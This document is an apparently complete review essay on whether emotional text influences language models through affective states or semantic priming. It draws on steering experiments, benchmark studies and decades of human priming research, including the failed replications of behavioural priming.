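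The fatigue result needs extra caution because, without the writing task, Llama was answering questions about an event it had never described. Fan also points out that the baseline had a shorter prompt and a different output format, either of which could have contributed. But concern about tariffs also fell by 0.42 without the writing task, and those questions don't depend on it. A prompt change with no emotional purpose moved this distant outcome far more than gratitude did, so a shift on a distant outcome is not a reliable sign of emotion.

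The injected directions had large effects on the near outcomes. At the second-highest of four strengths, the gratitude direction raised elevation by 2.03 points over the no-injection baseline and concern about tariffs by 0.53. The lack-of-control direction raised fatigue, the near outcome, at every strength but never increased the desire for predictability, the distant one. In the one exception, Fan reversed that direction so that it pointed toward being in control, and the desire for predictability fell by 0.55 while fatigue barely changed.

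These results are limited evidence about natural spillover because Fan added the direction at every token, including those in the tariff questions. Steering therefore renews the effect during the question, whereas an effect from ordinary writing has to last until the model reaches a distant question. The directions also mix emotion with topic. A simple classifier could separate the gratitude texts from the morning routines perfectly by vocabulary alone, so the gratitude direction may partly represent talk of friends and favors rather than emotion.

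### Emotional sentences before test questions

The six benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used cover a wider range of tasks than the twin experiments. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.3-70B answered 95.0 percent of problems correctly with no emotional sentence, and between 94.6 and 95.1 percent with one of six emotional sentences before the problem. Moving the sentence to the middle or the end made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to between 87 and 93 percent.

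The wider spread on questions about social situations fits priming, since those questions are about people's feelings and intentions, but it fits an affective state equally well. However, the same emotion helped one model and hurt another. Either explanation would be more convincing if an emotion such as fear changed different models' answers in the same direction. The inconsistent pattern could mean only that social questions are more sensitive to any change in the prompt.

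An average near zero could also hide larger effects that cancel out across questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to pick the most helpful emotion for each question, and its choices gave better results than using the same emotion throughout. They conclude that emotional wording carries a weak but usable signal. But they did not train a network to choose among six unemotional sentences. If any change of wording helps with some questions and hurts with others, such a network might have done just as well.

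The emotional sentences were often about the question itself. This makes the user's emotion integral to the task rather than incidental, which further limits what the study can show about spillover. In the angry version of a question about saving for a vacation, for example, the user first exclaims, "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

### Choices in strategic games

Lin and colleagues steered small models toward six emotions and found effects on distant tasks. Their scenarios set seven economic games in the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary jobs. They also removed emotional wording from the answer options, which makes it less likely that an activated emotion word would favor an option because it contains a similar word.

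The size of each shift was measured as |*y*ₑ − *y*₀| / *R*, where *y*ₑ is the model's choice under emotion steering, *y*₀ is its choice without steering and *R* is the range of possible choices. A second measure, of whether the shift was humanlike, was (*y*ₑ − *y*₀) / *R* multiplied by +1 if people with that emotion tend to choose higher, −1 if they tend to choose lower and 0 if the human effect is weak or absent. Both measures were averaged over all the scenarios.

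When Llama-3.2-3B reasoned step by step, emotion steering moved its choices by an average of 28 percent of the possible range, while steering in a random direction moved them by 29 percent. All 23 models in the main comparison showed the same pattern, so the large shifts in distant tasks were not specific to emotion. Disturbing a small model's activations is apparently enough to change many of its decisions. Fan's experiment did not test a random direction, so some of the shifts it found on distant outcomes may have the same cause.

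The humanlike part of the shift was much smaller, but it suggests that emotion had an effect. For Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 0.067 under emotion steering and 0.004 under the random direction. Other models, including the three from Google's Gemma family, showed almost no humanlike shift even though their choices changed a lot.

Much of the humanlike shift came from one decision, whether to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Zamba2-2.7B, one of the models with the clearest result, had a humanlike shift of about 0.33 when responding to offers but only about 0.06 across all the games. Rejecting a stingy offer is closely tied in meaning to anger and disgust, so semantic priming could explain why emotion directions had a humanlike effect there.

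### What the gradient supports

Comparing models with people on the same task makes the results less ambiguous, since a task that mood doesn't affect should show no change in either. The experiment on lack of control is the most useful here. The twins' self-ratings moved three times as much as people's, so if those ratings reflected a stronger state, the twins' desire for predictability should also have risen more than people's, but it rose less. The gratitude results lean toward the opposite conclusion, but the twins' shift on the distant measure was not reliable in that experiment.

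The results for sealed-bid auctions agree with those for lack of control. Lin and colleagues' review lists an effect on human bidding for all six emotions, but the humanlike shift was close to zero in nearly every model. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* also reports no significant average effect of induced emotion in its gambling experiments, although mood does influence humans on the task it used.

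Given these results, a strong, humanlike affective state is unlikely to be the main cause of the large effects near the source. Semantic priming explains them more simply. A weak state could still exist, particularly one that affects only a few kinds of judgment, and the distant outcomes measured so far are too few and too insensitive to detect it.

The twins' prompts might also explain why the distant measure shifted so little. Each prompt contains hundreds of answers describing a person's lasting traits, and desire for predictability is partly a lasting trait. One paragraph about a bad day may change a twin's answers about how the person feels now without changing its answers about what the person is like. In that case, the effect would fall off steeply because the model is playing a well-specified character, and it might fall off less steeply in a model with no such profile.

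## How semantic priming works in people and in language models

Semantic priming is the simplest explanation when emotion spills over only into topics close to its source. But the term comes from experiments that mostly used single words and measured differences in response time of a few hundredths of a second, a much narrower setup than an accident story followed by a question about restaurants.

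### Words that speed up other words

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed people two strings at once and asked them to answer yes only if both were words. People accepted related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", 85 milliseconds faster on average than unrelated pairs, such as "nurse" and "butter" (855 versus 940 milliseconds), even though the correct answer did not depend on whether the words were related.

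Collins and Loftus explained results like this in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975). They described memory as a network in which each concept is a node linked to related concepts. Reading "bread" activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links, weakening with distance and fading with time. "Butter" is then already partly active when the person reads it, so it is easier to recognize. Activation that reaches a node from several neighbors adds up.

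Priming can also come from expectation. In *Semantic Priming and Retrieval from Lexical Memory* (1977), Neely told people to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the word "body". When the second word followed the first by only 250 milliseconds, "body" still sped up responses to "heart" but not to "door". With 700 milliseconds, people had time to use the instruction, so they responded faster to "door" and slower to "heart", which they weren't expecting. Automatic activation is quick and doesn't depend on instructions, while expectation takes longer and slows responses to unexpected words.

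If a language model gives a gloomier estimate after an accident story, the story may have activated ideas of loss, or the model may have inferred that the user wants gloomy answers. Both would change its output in the same way, and timing cannot separate them because the model runs every token through the same layers.

### Emotions as nodes in the network

In *Mood and Memory* (1981), the psychologist Gordon Bower added emotions to the network. In his theory, sadness is a node linked to sad memories, words such as "loss", the events that typically cause sadness, and its facial expressions and bodily reactions. A bereavement activates the node strongly, and the activation spreads to whatever is linked to it. A sad person therefore remembers funerals more easily than parties and takes an ambiguous remark as a slight.

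If Bower is right, a mood biases thinking by priming, so the choice between affective state and semantic priming is partly a false one. An affective state still differs from semantic priming in how strongly it activates the emotion node, how long the node stays active and how much of the network the activation reaches. Reading "sad" in a crossword may activate the node weakly and briefly, whereas a bereavement activates it enough to involve the body and keeps it active for days.

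The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude resemble Bower's nodes, because strengthening one changes both what the model writes and what it does. In Bower's terms, Goldenberg and Gross object that Claude's node for desperation is linked to knowledge about desperate people but not to the bodily and mental changes that make up the emotion.

The theory has a mixed record. Bower and Mayer reported in 1985 that they could not replicate one of its best-known findings, that people remember material better in the mood in which they learned it.

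### Shared meaning and shared valence

Words with related meanings often have the same valence. "Snake" and "spider" are both animals and both unpleasant, so if "snake" speeds up responses to "spider", either similarity could be responsible. Psychologists call the effect of shared valence affective or evaluative priming. In *Preferences and Inferences in Encoding Visual Objects* (2004), Storbeck and Robinson separated the two effects by varying category and valence independently, using pairs that share only a valence, such as "kitten" and "angel", or only a category, such as "kitten" and "rat".

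In their first study, 46 students made lexical decisions about animal words and religious words, each shown after a 200-millisecond prime. Students took 609 milliseconds when the prime and target came from the same category and 621 when they did not. Shared valence made no reliable difference (617 milliseconds with it, 614 without). In a second study, 43 people judged whether each word was good or bad, a task that should favor valence priming. They still responded 35 milliseconds faster when the words shared a category, but shared valence did not speed up their responses.

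Two further studies used pictures of dogs, rabbits, snakes and spiders as primes. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Study and task | Same animal, same valence | Different animal, same valence | Different animal, different valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words over pictures: word or nonword? | 691 | 777 | 751 |
| Words over pictures: good or bad? | 634 | 708 | 719 |
| Pairs of pictures: which animal? | 598 | 625 | 617 |
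| Pairs of pictures: good or bad? | 586 | 625 | 622 |

If valence alone caused priming, people would be slower in the last column than in the middle one. They were slower in only one row, by 11 milliseconds, and Storbeck and Robinson give that difference little weight because it did not appear in the other picture study.

Affective priming did appear in one study, where all the words in a block came from a single category. That study had only 11 participants, but it shows that the words could produce the effect. Storbeck and Robinson suggest that people identify what something is before they retrieve whether it is good or bad, and may skip the second step if knowing the category is enough.

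Hu and Liu (2019), in *The Affective Meaning of Words is Constrained by the Conceptual Meaning*, found a similar result with 36 Chinese students. Every emotional prime had the same valence as its target, but some pairs were closely associated ("happiness" and "bride") and others were not ("shabby" and "wolf"). Separate raters scored the association at 7.5 out of nine for the close pairs and 2.7 for the others. Only the close pairs produced faster responses than neutral primes did. They describe this as affective priming that depends on meaning, but it can be read more simply as ordinary semantic priming, with no detectable effect of shared valence. Their second experiment fits this reading, since closely associated words primed each other even when their valences were opposite, as with "cowardly" and "brave".

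Other laboratories have found affective priming more often, particularly when people judge whether words are good or bad. Rohr and Wentura (2022), in *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition*, review three decades of this work and argue that the usual effect is weak evidence about emotion. If the task is to press "good" or "bad", an unpleasant prime prepares the "bad" response, which helps when the target is unpleasant and interferes when it is pleasant. A number task with no emotional content can produce the same kind of conflict.

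Pronouncing a word aloud removes that conflict, because good and bad words no longer require different responses. Early pronunciation experiments found affective priming. Later, one team found no effect in five experiments, and another found in six that people responded more slowly when the prime and target matched in valence. A preregistered replication of a more promising version, with pictures as primes, found no significant effect once the researchers had removed other links in meaning between the primes and targets. Rohr and Wentura conclude that an unpleasant concept does not activate all the others just because they are unpleasant too.

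This makes it less plausible, at least for people, that a story about a stabbing raises estimates of flood deaths by activating a very broad idea such as "bad things". If "bad" connected concepts that well, "devil" should speed up "jagged" reliably, and it usually doesn't. (A vivid story may activate the idea of misfortune far more strongly than a word shown for a fifth of a second, so the word experiments don't rule this out.)

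Valence matters more when the task draws attention to it. In one experiment that Rohr and Wentura describe, people spent three-quarters of the trials either judging words as good or bad or sorting them into people and objects. On the remaining trials, they read a word aloud. A prime with the same valence as the word helped them read it only if the other trials involved judging words as good or bad. An anxiety questionnaire keeps attention on good and bad feelings, so emotional text could affect its scores much more than it affects other tasks, even without a lasting emotional state.

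### Activating a concept without the feeling

Rohr and Wentura distinguish "cold" knowledge that something is unpleasant from a "hot" response, which involves the body or a change in feeling. They find evidence against hot affect in evaluative priming, but not enough to rule it out. An existing mood can change how strongly people respond to primes, but that does not mean the primes produce a mood.

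In *Emotion Concepts and Emotional States in Social Judgment and Categorization* (2002), Innes-Ker and Niedenthal directly compared activating an emotion concept with inducing the emotion itself. To activate a concept without the feeling, they used a sentence-unscrambling task, which Abbassi, Blanchette and colleagues describe in *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied* (2015). People made a four-word sentence from each set of five jumbled words. Thirty of the sentences described happy or sad situations, such as "the guest felt satisfied", and fifteen neutral ones disguised the purpose of the task.

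Innes-Ker and Niedenthal found that unscrambling happy or sad sentences made people faster at recognizing words that matched the emotion, but did not change how they said they felt. After the happy sentences, for example, people were quicker to recognize "sunbeam", which has a pleasant association but does not name an emotion. The researchers also asked people to judge an ambiguously described person. Inducing a happy or sad state shifted these judgments toward that emotion, but unscrambling the sentences did not.

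This study is some of the best human evidence that the distinction between semantic priming and affective state matters, because primed concepts affected responses to words but not a social judgment. Its weak point is its reliance on self-report to show that unscrambling produced no emotion. Abbassi and colleagues note other research in which the task caused slight changes in the face and body.

*Predictive biases in emotional perception* (Leclerc, Nalborczyk and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of mood and primes in the same people. The researchers showed 84 people faces that blended a happy and a sad expression and asked whether each looked positive or negative. Before each blended face, another face appeared for 33 milliseconds, sometimes hidden between two masking images. The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches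 one of two boundaries. In this model, a bias can affect the starting point, which may be closer to one boundary before any evidence arrives, or the drift rate, which is how fast the evidence builds toward one answer.

In the 53 participants without a mood disorder, masked happy faces moved the starting point toward "positive". Mood did not move it, and the data were about six times more likely if mood had no effect there than if it had one. Mood may have affected the drift rate, but the data were only about 2.6 times more likely if it did than if it didn't. Unmasked happy faces changed the drift rate too, so the two parameters don't cleanly separate the effects of primes from those of moods. Leclerc and colleagues also measured participants' existing moods rather than inducing them, so people in different moods may have differed in other ways.

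### What earlier words do in a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns during training that "nurse" is more likely in a text that has mentioned a doctor. When "nurse" could come next, attention retrieves information from "doctor" and adds it to the residual stream, where it can raise the score for "nurse". Unlike Collins and Loftus's network, a transformer has no fixed links for activation to travel along. The stored keys and values for "doctor" also don't fade as activation does in their network, though later text may draw attention away from them.

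The score for a possible next token is called a logit. If *z* stands for the logit, the model gives each token a probability proportional to *e*^*z*. For any two words A and B, this means

ln(*p*(A) / *p*(B)) = *z*(A) − *z*(B).

The left side is the log-odds of A against B, so anything that raises A's score by 0.4 more than B's raises the log-odds by 0.4.

This example uses invented numbers. A model has to complete the sentence "The restaurant chain will probably" with either "fail" or "grow". In a fresh conversation, it gives "fail" a probability of 30 percent, so the log-odds of "fail" are ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85. When the icy-bridge story is in the context window, attention to words such as "crash" adds 0.5 to the score for "fail" and 0.1 to the score for "grow". The log-odds rise by 0.4 to −0.45, and the probability of "fail" rises to 1 / (1 + *e*^0.45), or 39 percent.

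Suppose the user has also pasted in accounts showing that the chain cannot pay its staff. The log-odds without the story might then be 3.0, a probability of 95.3 percent. Adding the same 0.4 raises the probability to 96.8 percent. The story changes the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but it raises the probability by nine percentage points in the first case and by 1.5 in the second.

This complicates comparisons between near and distant outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found almost no effect on arithmetic, which is further in meaning from emotion than social questions are, but the models probably also gave their arithmetic answers higher probabilities to begin with. To separate the effects of distance in meaning and starting probability, researchers could measure shifts in log-odds directly, or choose questions on which the model's starting probabilities are similar. Written answers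 can hide a shift completely. If the software always picks the most likely word and that word is "grow", the model writes it whether its probability is 30 or 39 percent.

### Early priming tests on language models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz tested a language model, BERT, with the psychologists' word pairs in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020). BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. They placed either a related or an unrelated word before a sentence with a gap and compared the probabilities that BERT gave the missing word. A related word such as "airplane" tended to make a missing word such as "pilot" more likely, and the effect shrank as the sentence itself gave more information about the missing word.

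Some of that shrinkage is to be expected from the restaurant example. But in the most informative sentences, a related word often made the target *less* likely, which a simple boost to related words cannot explain. Even in a small, old model, the effect of a prime depended on the rest of the sentence.

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues studied longer outputs in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). The title comes from a prompt that says a man likes yellow and asks the model to continue a sentence about his job. GPT-4o made him a school bus driver. The researchers call this semantic leakage, meaning that a concept in the prompt influences the output in a way the prompt does not justify. They compared each output with one from a control prompt that left the concept out, and measured which was closer in meaning to the concept. Without leakage, the output from the full prompt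 should be closer about half the time. For all 13 models, it was closer significantly more often than that.

Leakage is a closer precedent for emotional spillover than BERT's predictions of missing words, because in leakage an irrelevant detail changes the content of an answer. A color can influence GPT-4o's choice of career for a person, and nobody would attribute that to an affective state in the model. An accident story could plausibly influence a business forecast in the same way. But these models are out of date, so the size of the effect in them is a poor guide to current ones.

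### When priming explains too much

If "priming" just means that earlier text made some later words more likely, it covers every effect of context. It would include a model correctly using a fact from the previous paragraph, staying in character as a shaken driver, or being in an affective state that works by retrieving earlier emotion. Calling an effect priming in this sense therefore doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

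The priming account can be tested if researchers choose a measure of relatedness before they see the results. Hu and Liu did this with independent raters, and for a model, researchers could also use association norms or a separate model's similarity scores. The account predicts that the shift in log-odds will be larger for questions more closely related to the induction, and about zero for questions that share only its valence. An equally large shift on unrelated questions would count against the account.

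Storbeck and Robinson's design adapts well to language models. A researcher could write two stories about a restaurant and two about a bridge, giving each topic one good ending and one bad ending, and then ask the model to estimate another restaurant's chances of success. The shared topic explains the effect if a bad ending lowers the estimate only when the story is about a restaurant, but it cannot be the reason if the bad bridge ending lowers the estimate equally. The restaurant stories need care because a model might reasonably treat one restaurant's failure as evidence about the next.

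To control for the vocabulary of an emotional story, a model could also unscramble sentences containing the same emotional words, without reading or writing about a connected episode. Priming by vocabulary should still produce the effect. If the effect disappears, it would need another explanation, but that could be the story's plot or narrator as easily as an affective state.

Someone could still attribute a distant effect to the activation of a very broad concept such as "bad". Researchers can test this by giving a model a list of unpleasant but unrelated words and measuring whether other unpleasant words become more likely across many unrelated sentences. In people, shared valence alone usually produces little priming. A model may well connect unpleasant concepts more strongly, because complaints tend to follow complaints in the text it was trained on. If so, priming could explain effects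 in models that it can't easily explain in people.

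## Why behavioral priming failed where semantic priming held

In the 1990s, some psychologists reported behavioral priming, in which activating a concept affects not only word recognition but also loosely related behavior, such as how fast a person walks. Very large studies have since confirmed semantic priming, but other laboratories have mostly failed to reproduce the best-known behavioral effects. If words rarely change loosely related behavior in people, priming is a weaker explanation for emotional effects that spread widely.

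### Word recognition at scale

*The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013) tested 768 people at four American universities. Two-thirds of them decided whether strings of letters were words, and the rest read words aloud. Each person responded to 1,661 targets over two sessions. Every target followed a related prime for some people and an unrelated one for others, so differences in difficulty between words could not produce the effect. In the first task, people recognized words 15 to 29 milliseconds faster after a related prime, depending on the strength of the association and the time between prime and target. People reading aloud were only three to nine milliseconds faster.

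*Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) extended the word-recognition test to 19 languages and 25,163 participants. A journal had accepted the researchers' plan before they collected any data, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Related primes sped up responses by 30.6 milliseconds on average, and the effect appeared in every language.

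Semantic priming is reliable only as an average across people and word pairs. When Buchanan and colleagues split each participant's trials in half, priming scores from the two halves correlated at just .08, so a participant who showed strong priming in one half was barely more likely than the others to show it in the other half. Priming for single word pairs is also unreliable. Heyman (2018) reports reliabilities of .08 to .35 for the pairs in Hutchison and colleagues' data, where 1 is perfect consistency.

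### Old age and walking speed

The most famous behavioral priming experiment is in Bargh, Chen and Burrows's *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996). Thirty students at New York University unscrambled sentences in what they thought was a language test. Half of them saw words that fit a stereotype of old people, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but no words about slowness. As each student left, a confederate with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk along 9.75 meters of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. In a repeat with thirty new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

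Bargh and colleagues considered whether words such as "lonely" and "helpless" had made the students sad, since sad people might walk slowly. They gave the same sentences to 33 other students and asked about their mood. The students who had seen the old-age words reported a slightly better mood, if anything, so the researchers rejected the emotional explanation. But a comparison of 33 students can reliably detect only a very large difference in mood.

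Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 students in Brussels and timed them with infrared sensors. Students took 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after neutral ones. The difference was small, statistically unreliable and the opposite of the predicted slowing.

Doyen and colleagues suspected that the experimenters' expectations had contributed to the original result. In a second experiment, they had ten experimenters test 50 students. They told half the experimenters that primed students would walk slowly and the other half that they would walk fast. The experimenters knew which students had seen the old-age words, and they timed each student with a stopwatch while the sensors recorded the actual times.

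| Experimenter expected primed students to be | Timed by | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Slow | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Fast | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |
| Fast | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |

Primed students really did walk more slowly when the experimenter expected them to, perhaps because the experimenter's own manner changed. The experimenters' beliefs also distorted their measurements. When they expected fast walking, their stopwatches showed primed students walking 0.63 seconds faster, but the sensors recorded almost no effect of the words.

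This does not prove that the experimenter's expectations produced the 1996 result. Bargh and colleagues report that the experimenter chose prepared packets at random so that he would not know which words a student had received. But he returned to the room after the student had finished, and Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheet was enough to reveal the condition. The second experiment by Doyen and colleagues also had even smaller groups than the original. They concluded that both the words and the experimenters' expectations played a part, which is a milder conclusion than their study's reputation suggests.

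The wider evidence on old-age words is inconclusive. *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog critical of priming research, pools 15 tests available by 2012. After correcting for selective publication, it estimates an effect of 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary), compared with 1.04 and 0.79 for the 1996 effects. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.71, so the effect could be absent or fairly large.

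### Professors and hooligans

A much larger test examined a different effect. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg had reported that people who imagined being a professor then answered 13 percent more trivia questions correctly than people who imagined being a soccer hooligan. In *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018), 40 laboratories repeated the experiment with a procedure Dijksterhuis had helped develop. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions, supposedly for another researcher's project.

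Twenty-three laboratories, with 4,493 students, met the criteria set in advance. Their students scored 0.14 percentage points higher after writing as a professor, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00. Across all 40 laboratories, the difference was −0.02 points. When Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reran their experiment, they had seen an effect only in men, but the 23 laboratories found none in either sex.

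About a third of the students saw no possible link between the two tasks and did not think the writing had affected their answers. In this subgroup, the professor condition did score 2.3 points higher. This could be a real effect that suspicion normally removes, since Bargh and colleagues also held that automatic priming depends on people not noticing the influence. However, the students answered the questions about a link after the quiz, so their performance may have affected what they said. When O'Donnell and colleagues checked the result in all 40 laboratories, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically reliable.

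### The case for behavioral priming

Defenders of behavioral priming can point to a meta-analysis by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), *From Primed Concepts to Action*, which combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected to an action or a goal. *On Priming Action*, a summary of the same analysis, puts the average effect at 0.33 to 0.35 standard deviations and describes it as only minimally biased by selective publication. The effect was larger when people valued the behavior or goal.

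Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a similar average, 0.37, in 351 studies that also included primes such as money and religion. They call behavioral priming a real psychological phenomenon. But their corrections for selective publication give very different answers depending on what they assume:

| Assumption or subset | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
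| No correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished effects only | 0.26 |
| Severe bias toward significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe bias toward significant results in one direction | 0.03 |
| Positive significant results 10,000 times likelier to appear | 0.14 |
| Preregistered effects only | 0.02 |

A bias in one direction is arguably the most realistic assumption, because priming researchers usually predicted which way behavior would change. Under that assumption, very little of the effect may remain. None of these corrections fully accounts for flexible analysis, such as measuring several behaviors and reporting only the one that changed, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the results.

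The preregistered studies, whose researchers filed their plans in advance, are the most direct check on both problems. Dai and colleagues answer that there are only 13 such effects, most of them from replications. Researchers who repeat a study also make choices that can weaken an effect, and they may find a failure easier to publish than a success. These are fair reasons not to rely on the 0.02 figure alone, but they are less convincing as a reply to the professor experiment, which had thousands of participants and the cooperation of an original author.

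The other main defense is that moderators, conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect, explain the failed replication. According to Replication Index, Bargh suggested that Doyen and colleagues had used so many old-age words that students noticed the theme, and that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. Both explanations are possible. When asked what the sentences were about, primed students in the study picked out a picture of an old person more often than chance. The team had surveyed 80 people to find suitable words, but that does not establish that the words were linked to slow walking.

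Critics reply that citing moderators can conceal failed replications. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that old-age words produced nonsignificant effects of only 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, and suggested that a judgment task before the walk had weakened the priming. Few readers would have counted this as a failed replication, because the paper's main result was a different one. If an innocuous task can remove three-quarters of an effect, nobody can predict when the effect will appear. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues more generally that small studies, flexible analysis and selective publication can make a weak or nonexistent effect look robust.

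### What separates the two records

Critics often call the failed effects "social priming". Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social About Social Priming*, dispute that the category is meaningful. The label covers very different outcomes. Judging a stranger as hostile after reading words about hostility is social, but it is a much shorter step from the prime than walking slowly after reading "bingo". Albarracin (2021) replies that some combination of "behavioral" and "priming" is worth keeping, as long as researchers distinguish primes that name a behavior from outcomes that are behaviors.

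The most intuitive reason for the difference is distance. In the word experiments, the target appears within about a second of the prime and is directly related to it in meaning. In the walking experiment, activation would have to spread from "Florida" to old age, then to slowness, and then affect a student's walking speed some minutes later. If activation weakens with each link and with time, as Collins and Loftus proposed, little of it should remain by the time the student walks.

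Dai and colleagues' data fit this account less neatly than expected. Primes that name a behavior, such as "help", are closer to the outcome than indirect primes, such as "church", but their effect was no larger. A supporter of behavioral priming could conclude that distance matters little, but a critic could answer that if most of the average effect comes from selective publication, there is no reason to expect closer primes to do better.

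The design of the experiments matters at least as much as distance. In Buchanan and colleagues' study, a participant who finished the session responded to 75 targets after related primes and 75 after unrelated ones. If the unit is the standard deviation of that person's response times, the standard error of the person's priming effect is about

√(1/75 + 1/75) = 0.16.

The average effect is only 0.12, so one person's result is mostly noise. Across 30 people, the standard error falls to 0.16 / √30, or 0.03, a quarter of the effect. Slow readers do not distort the comparison because they are slow in both conditions.

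Each walking experiment also had 30 people, but each student was in only one group and walked the corridor once. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 is √(1/15 + 1/15), or 0.37 standard deviations of walking time. A difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published effect from an experiment of this size will look large, even when the true effect is small or zero. A true effect of 0.42 would give two significant results in a row only about 4 percent of the time, according to Replication Index.

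The distance in meaning between prime and response usually varies with the study's design, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. In one exception, Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch (2016) had people play many rounds of a simulated card game and found that words such as "gamble" made them likelier to bet. Behavior can apparently respond to a prime when the prime is close in meaning to the behavior and researchers measure each person repeatedly, but this is far from showing that a word about old age makes somebody walk more slowly.

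### What carries over to language models

In people, this record is evidence against semantic priming as the cause of large, distant effects. If a frightening story changes someone's opinion of a logo, a change in mood is a more plausible explanation than a few activated words. However, many mood experiments also measure each person only once.

The same inference is much weaker for a language model. In a person, the word "old" has to change how they walk, whereas a model declines a gamble, rates a logo or forecasts a bankruptcy by choosing words, with the emotional story still in its context window. Semantic leakage, as in GPT-4o's school bus driver, shows that an irrelevant word can change which words a model chooses. The professor experiment might also turn out differently with a model, because wrong answers would fit a text that seemed to be written by a hooligan.

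Weak behavioral priming in people is therefore not evidence that priming is weak in models. The 30-millisecond effect doesn't show how strong priming is in models either, because it is a difference in how fast people respond, not in what they answer. Researchers have to measure priming in the model itself, using unemotional words. If a list of old-age words changed a model's answers to unrelated questions as much as an accident story did, the story's effect would not need an emotional explanation.

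Experiments on models are also vulnerable to many of the faults that damaged behavioral priming research. Buchanan and colleagues note that researchers traditionally chose word pairs that had produced the expected result in pilot studies, and recommend defining how similar the words are before seeing any results. Someone studying a model can try fifty stories in an afternoon and report only the three that worked. Testing six emotions on seven tasks gives 42 comparisons, of which about two would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

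Running a model many times can hide how few stimuli a study used. A thousand answers after one accident story give a precise estimate of that story's effect, but little evidence about accident stories in general. Ben-Zion and colleagues, for example, used only five trauma narratives. Heyman's reliability figures are a reason for caution here, because a reliable average across hundreds of word pairs did not make the effect for any single pair reliable.

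Experimenter expectancy can also affect studies of language models. If a person or another model grades how gloomy an answer is after seeing the story that preceded it, the grade may be biased toward what the story leads the grader to expect, as Doyen and colleagues' experimenters were biased when they timed participants with stopwatches. Hiding the story from the grader prevents this, but the wording of a prompt can still reveal the hypothesis to the model being tested.

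Researchers in this field may be even more tempted to explain failed replications by moderators, because companies retire models so quickly. If a result fails to appear in a newer model, a researcher can always blame the change of model, much as Bargh blamed the change of country. The failure would be more informative if the researcher had said beforehand which kinds of model should show the effect, and why.

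## Feelings as information and the effect of naming their source

If a few activated words rarely change what people do, some other process must explain why reading about one stranger's death made people expect more bankruptcies and divorces. The leading candidate is affect-as-information, the theory that people treat their current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging. It predicts that a feeling will stop influencing a judgment once the person realizes that something else caused the feeling. Psychologists have used this prediction since the early 1980s to test whether feelings are behind an effect, but primed concepts can also stop influencing judgments once people recognize their source.

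### How a feeling enters a judgment

Suppose a woman reads the icy-bridge story, feels uneasy and then has to decide whether a restaurant chain is a good investment. Weighing all the facts would take a long time, so she implicitly asks herself, "How do I feel about it?" She notices the unease, takes it for her reaction to the restaurants and concludes that the investment is risky. This mistake, called misattribution, is taking a feeling caused by one thing to be a reaction to another. If a friend remarks that the story was upsetting, she may attribute the unease to the story and go back to the facts. Psychologists call this discounting, meaning that a feeling has less influence once its true source is obvious.

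Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, argues that people misattribute feelings by default because they are more sensitive to their feelings than to where the feelings come from. They usually assume, without needing to reason consciously, that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. Discounting the feeling requires some conscious reasoning, so time pressure should increase the influence of a mood, as Siemer and Reisenzein found in 1998.

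In Bower's network theory, a sad mood makes judgments gloomy by bringing gloomy material to mind. Schwarz instead treats the feeling itself as evidence, and what it implies depends on the question. In a 1993 experiment by Leonard Martin and colleagues, people in happy or sad moods listed birds. When the question was whether they were satisfied with their list, happy people took their good mood as a sign that they were and stopped, while sad people kept going. When the question was whether they were enjoying the task, happy people continued and sad people stopped.

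The influence of a feeling also depends on how relevant it seems and what else the person knows. People rely on their moods more when choosing for themselves than for someone else, and less when they know the subject well.

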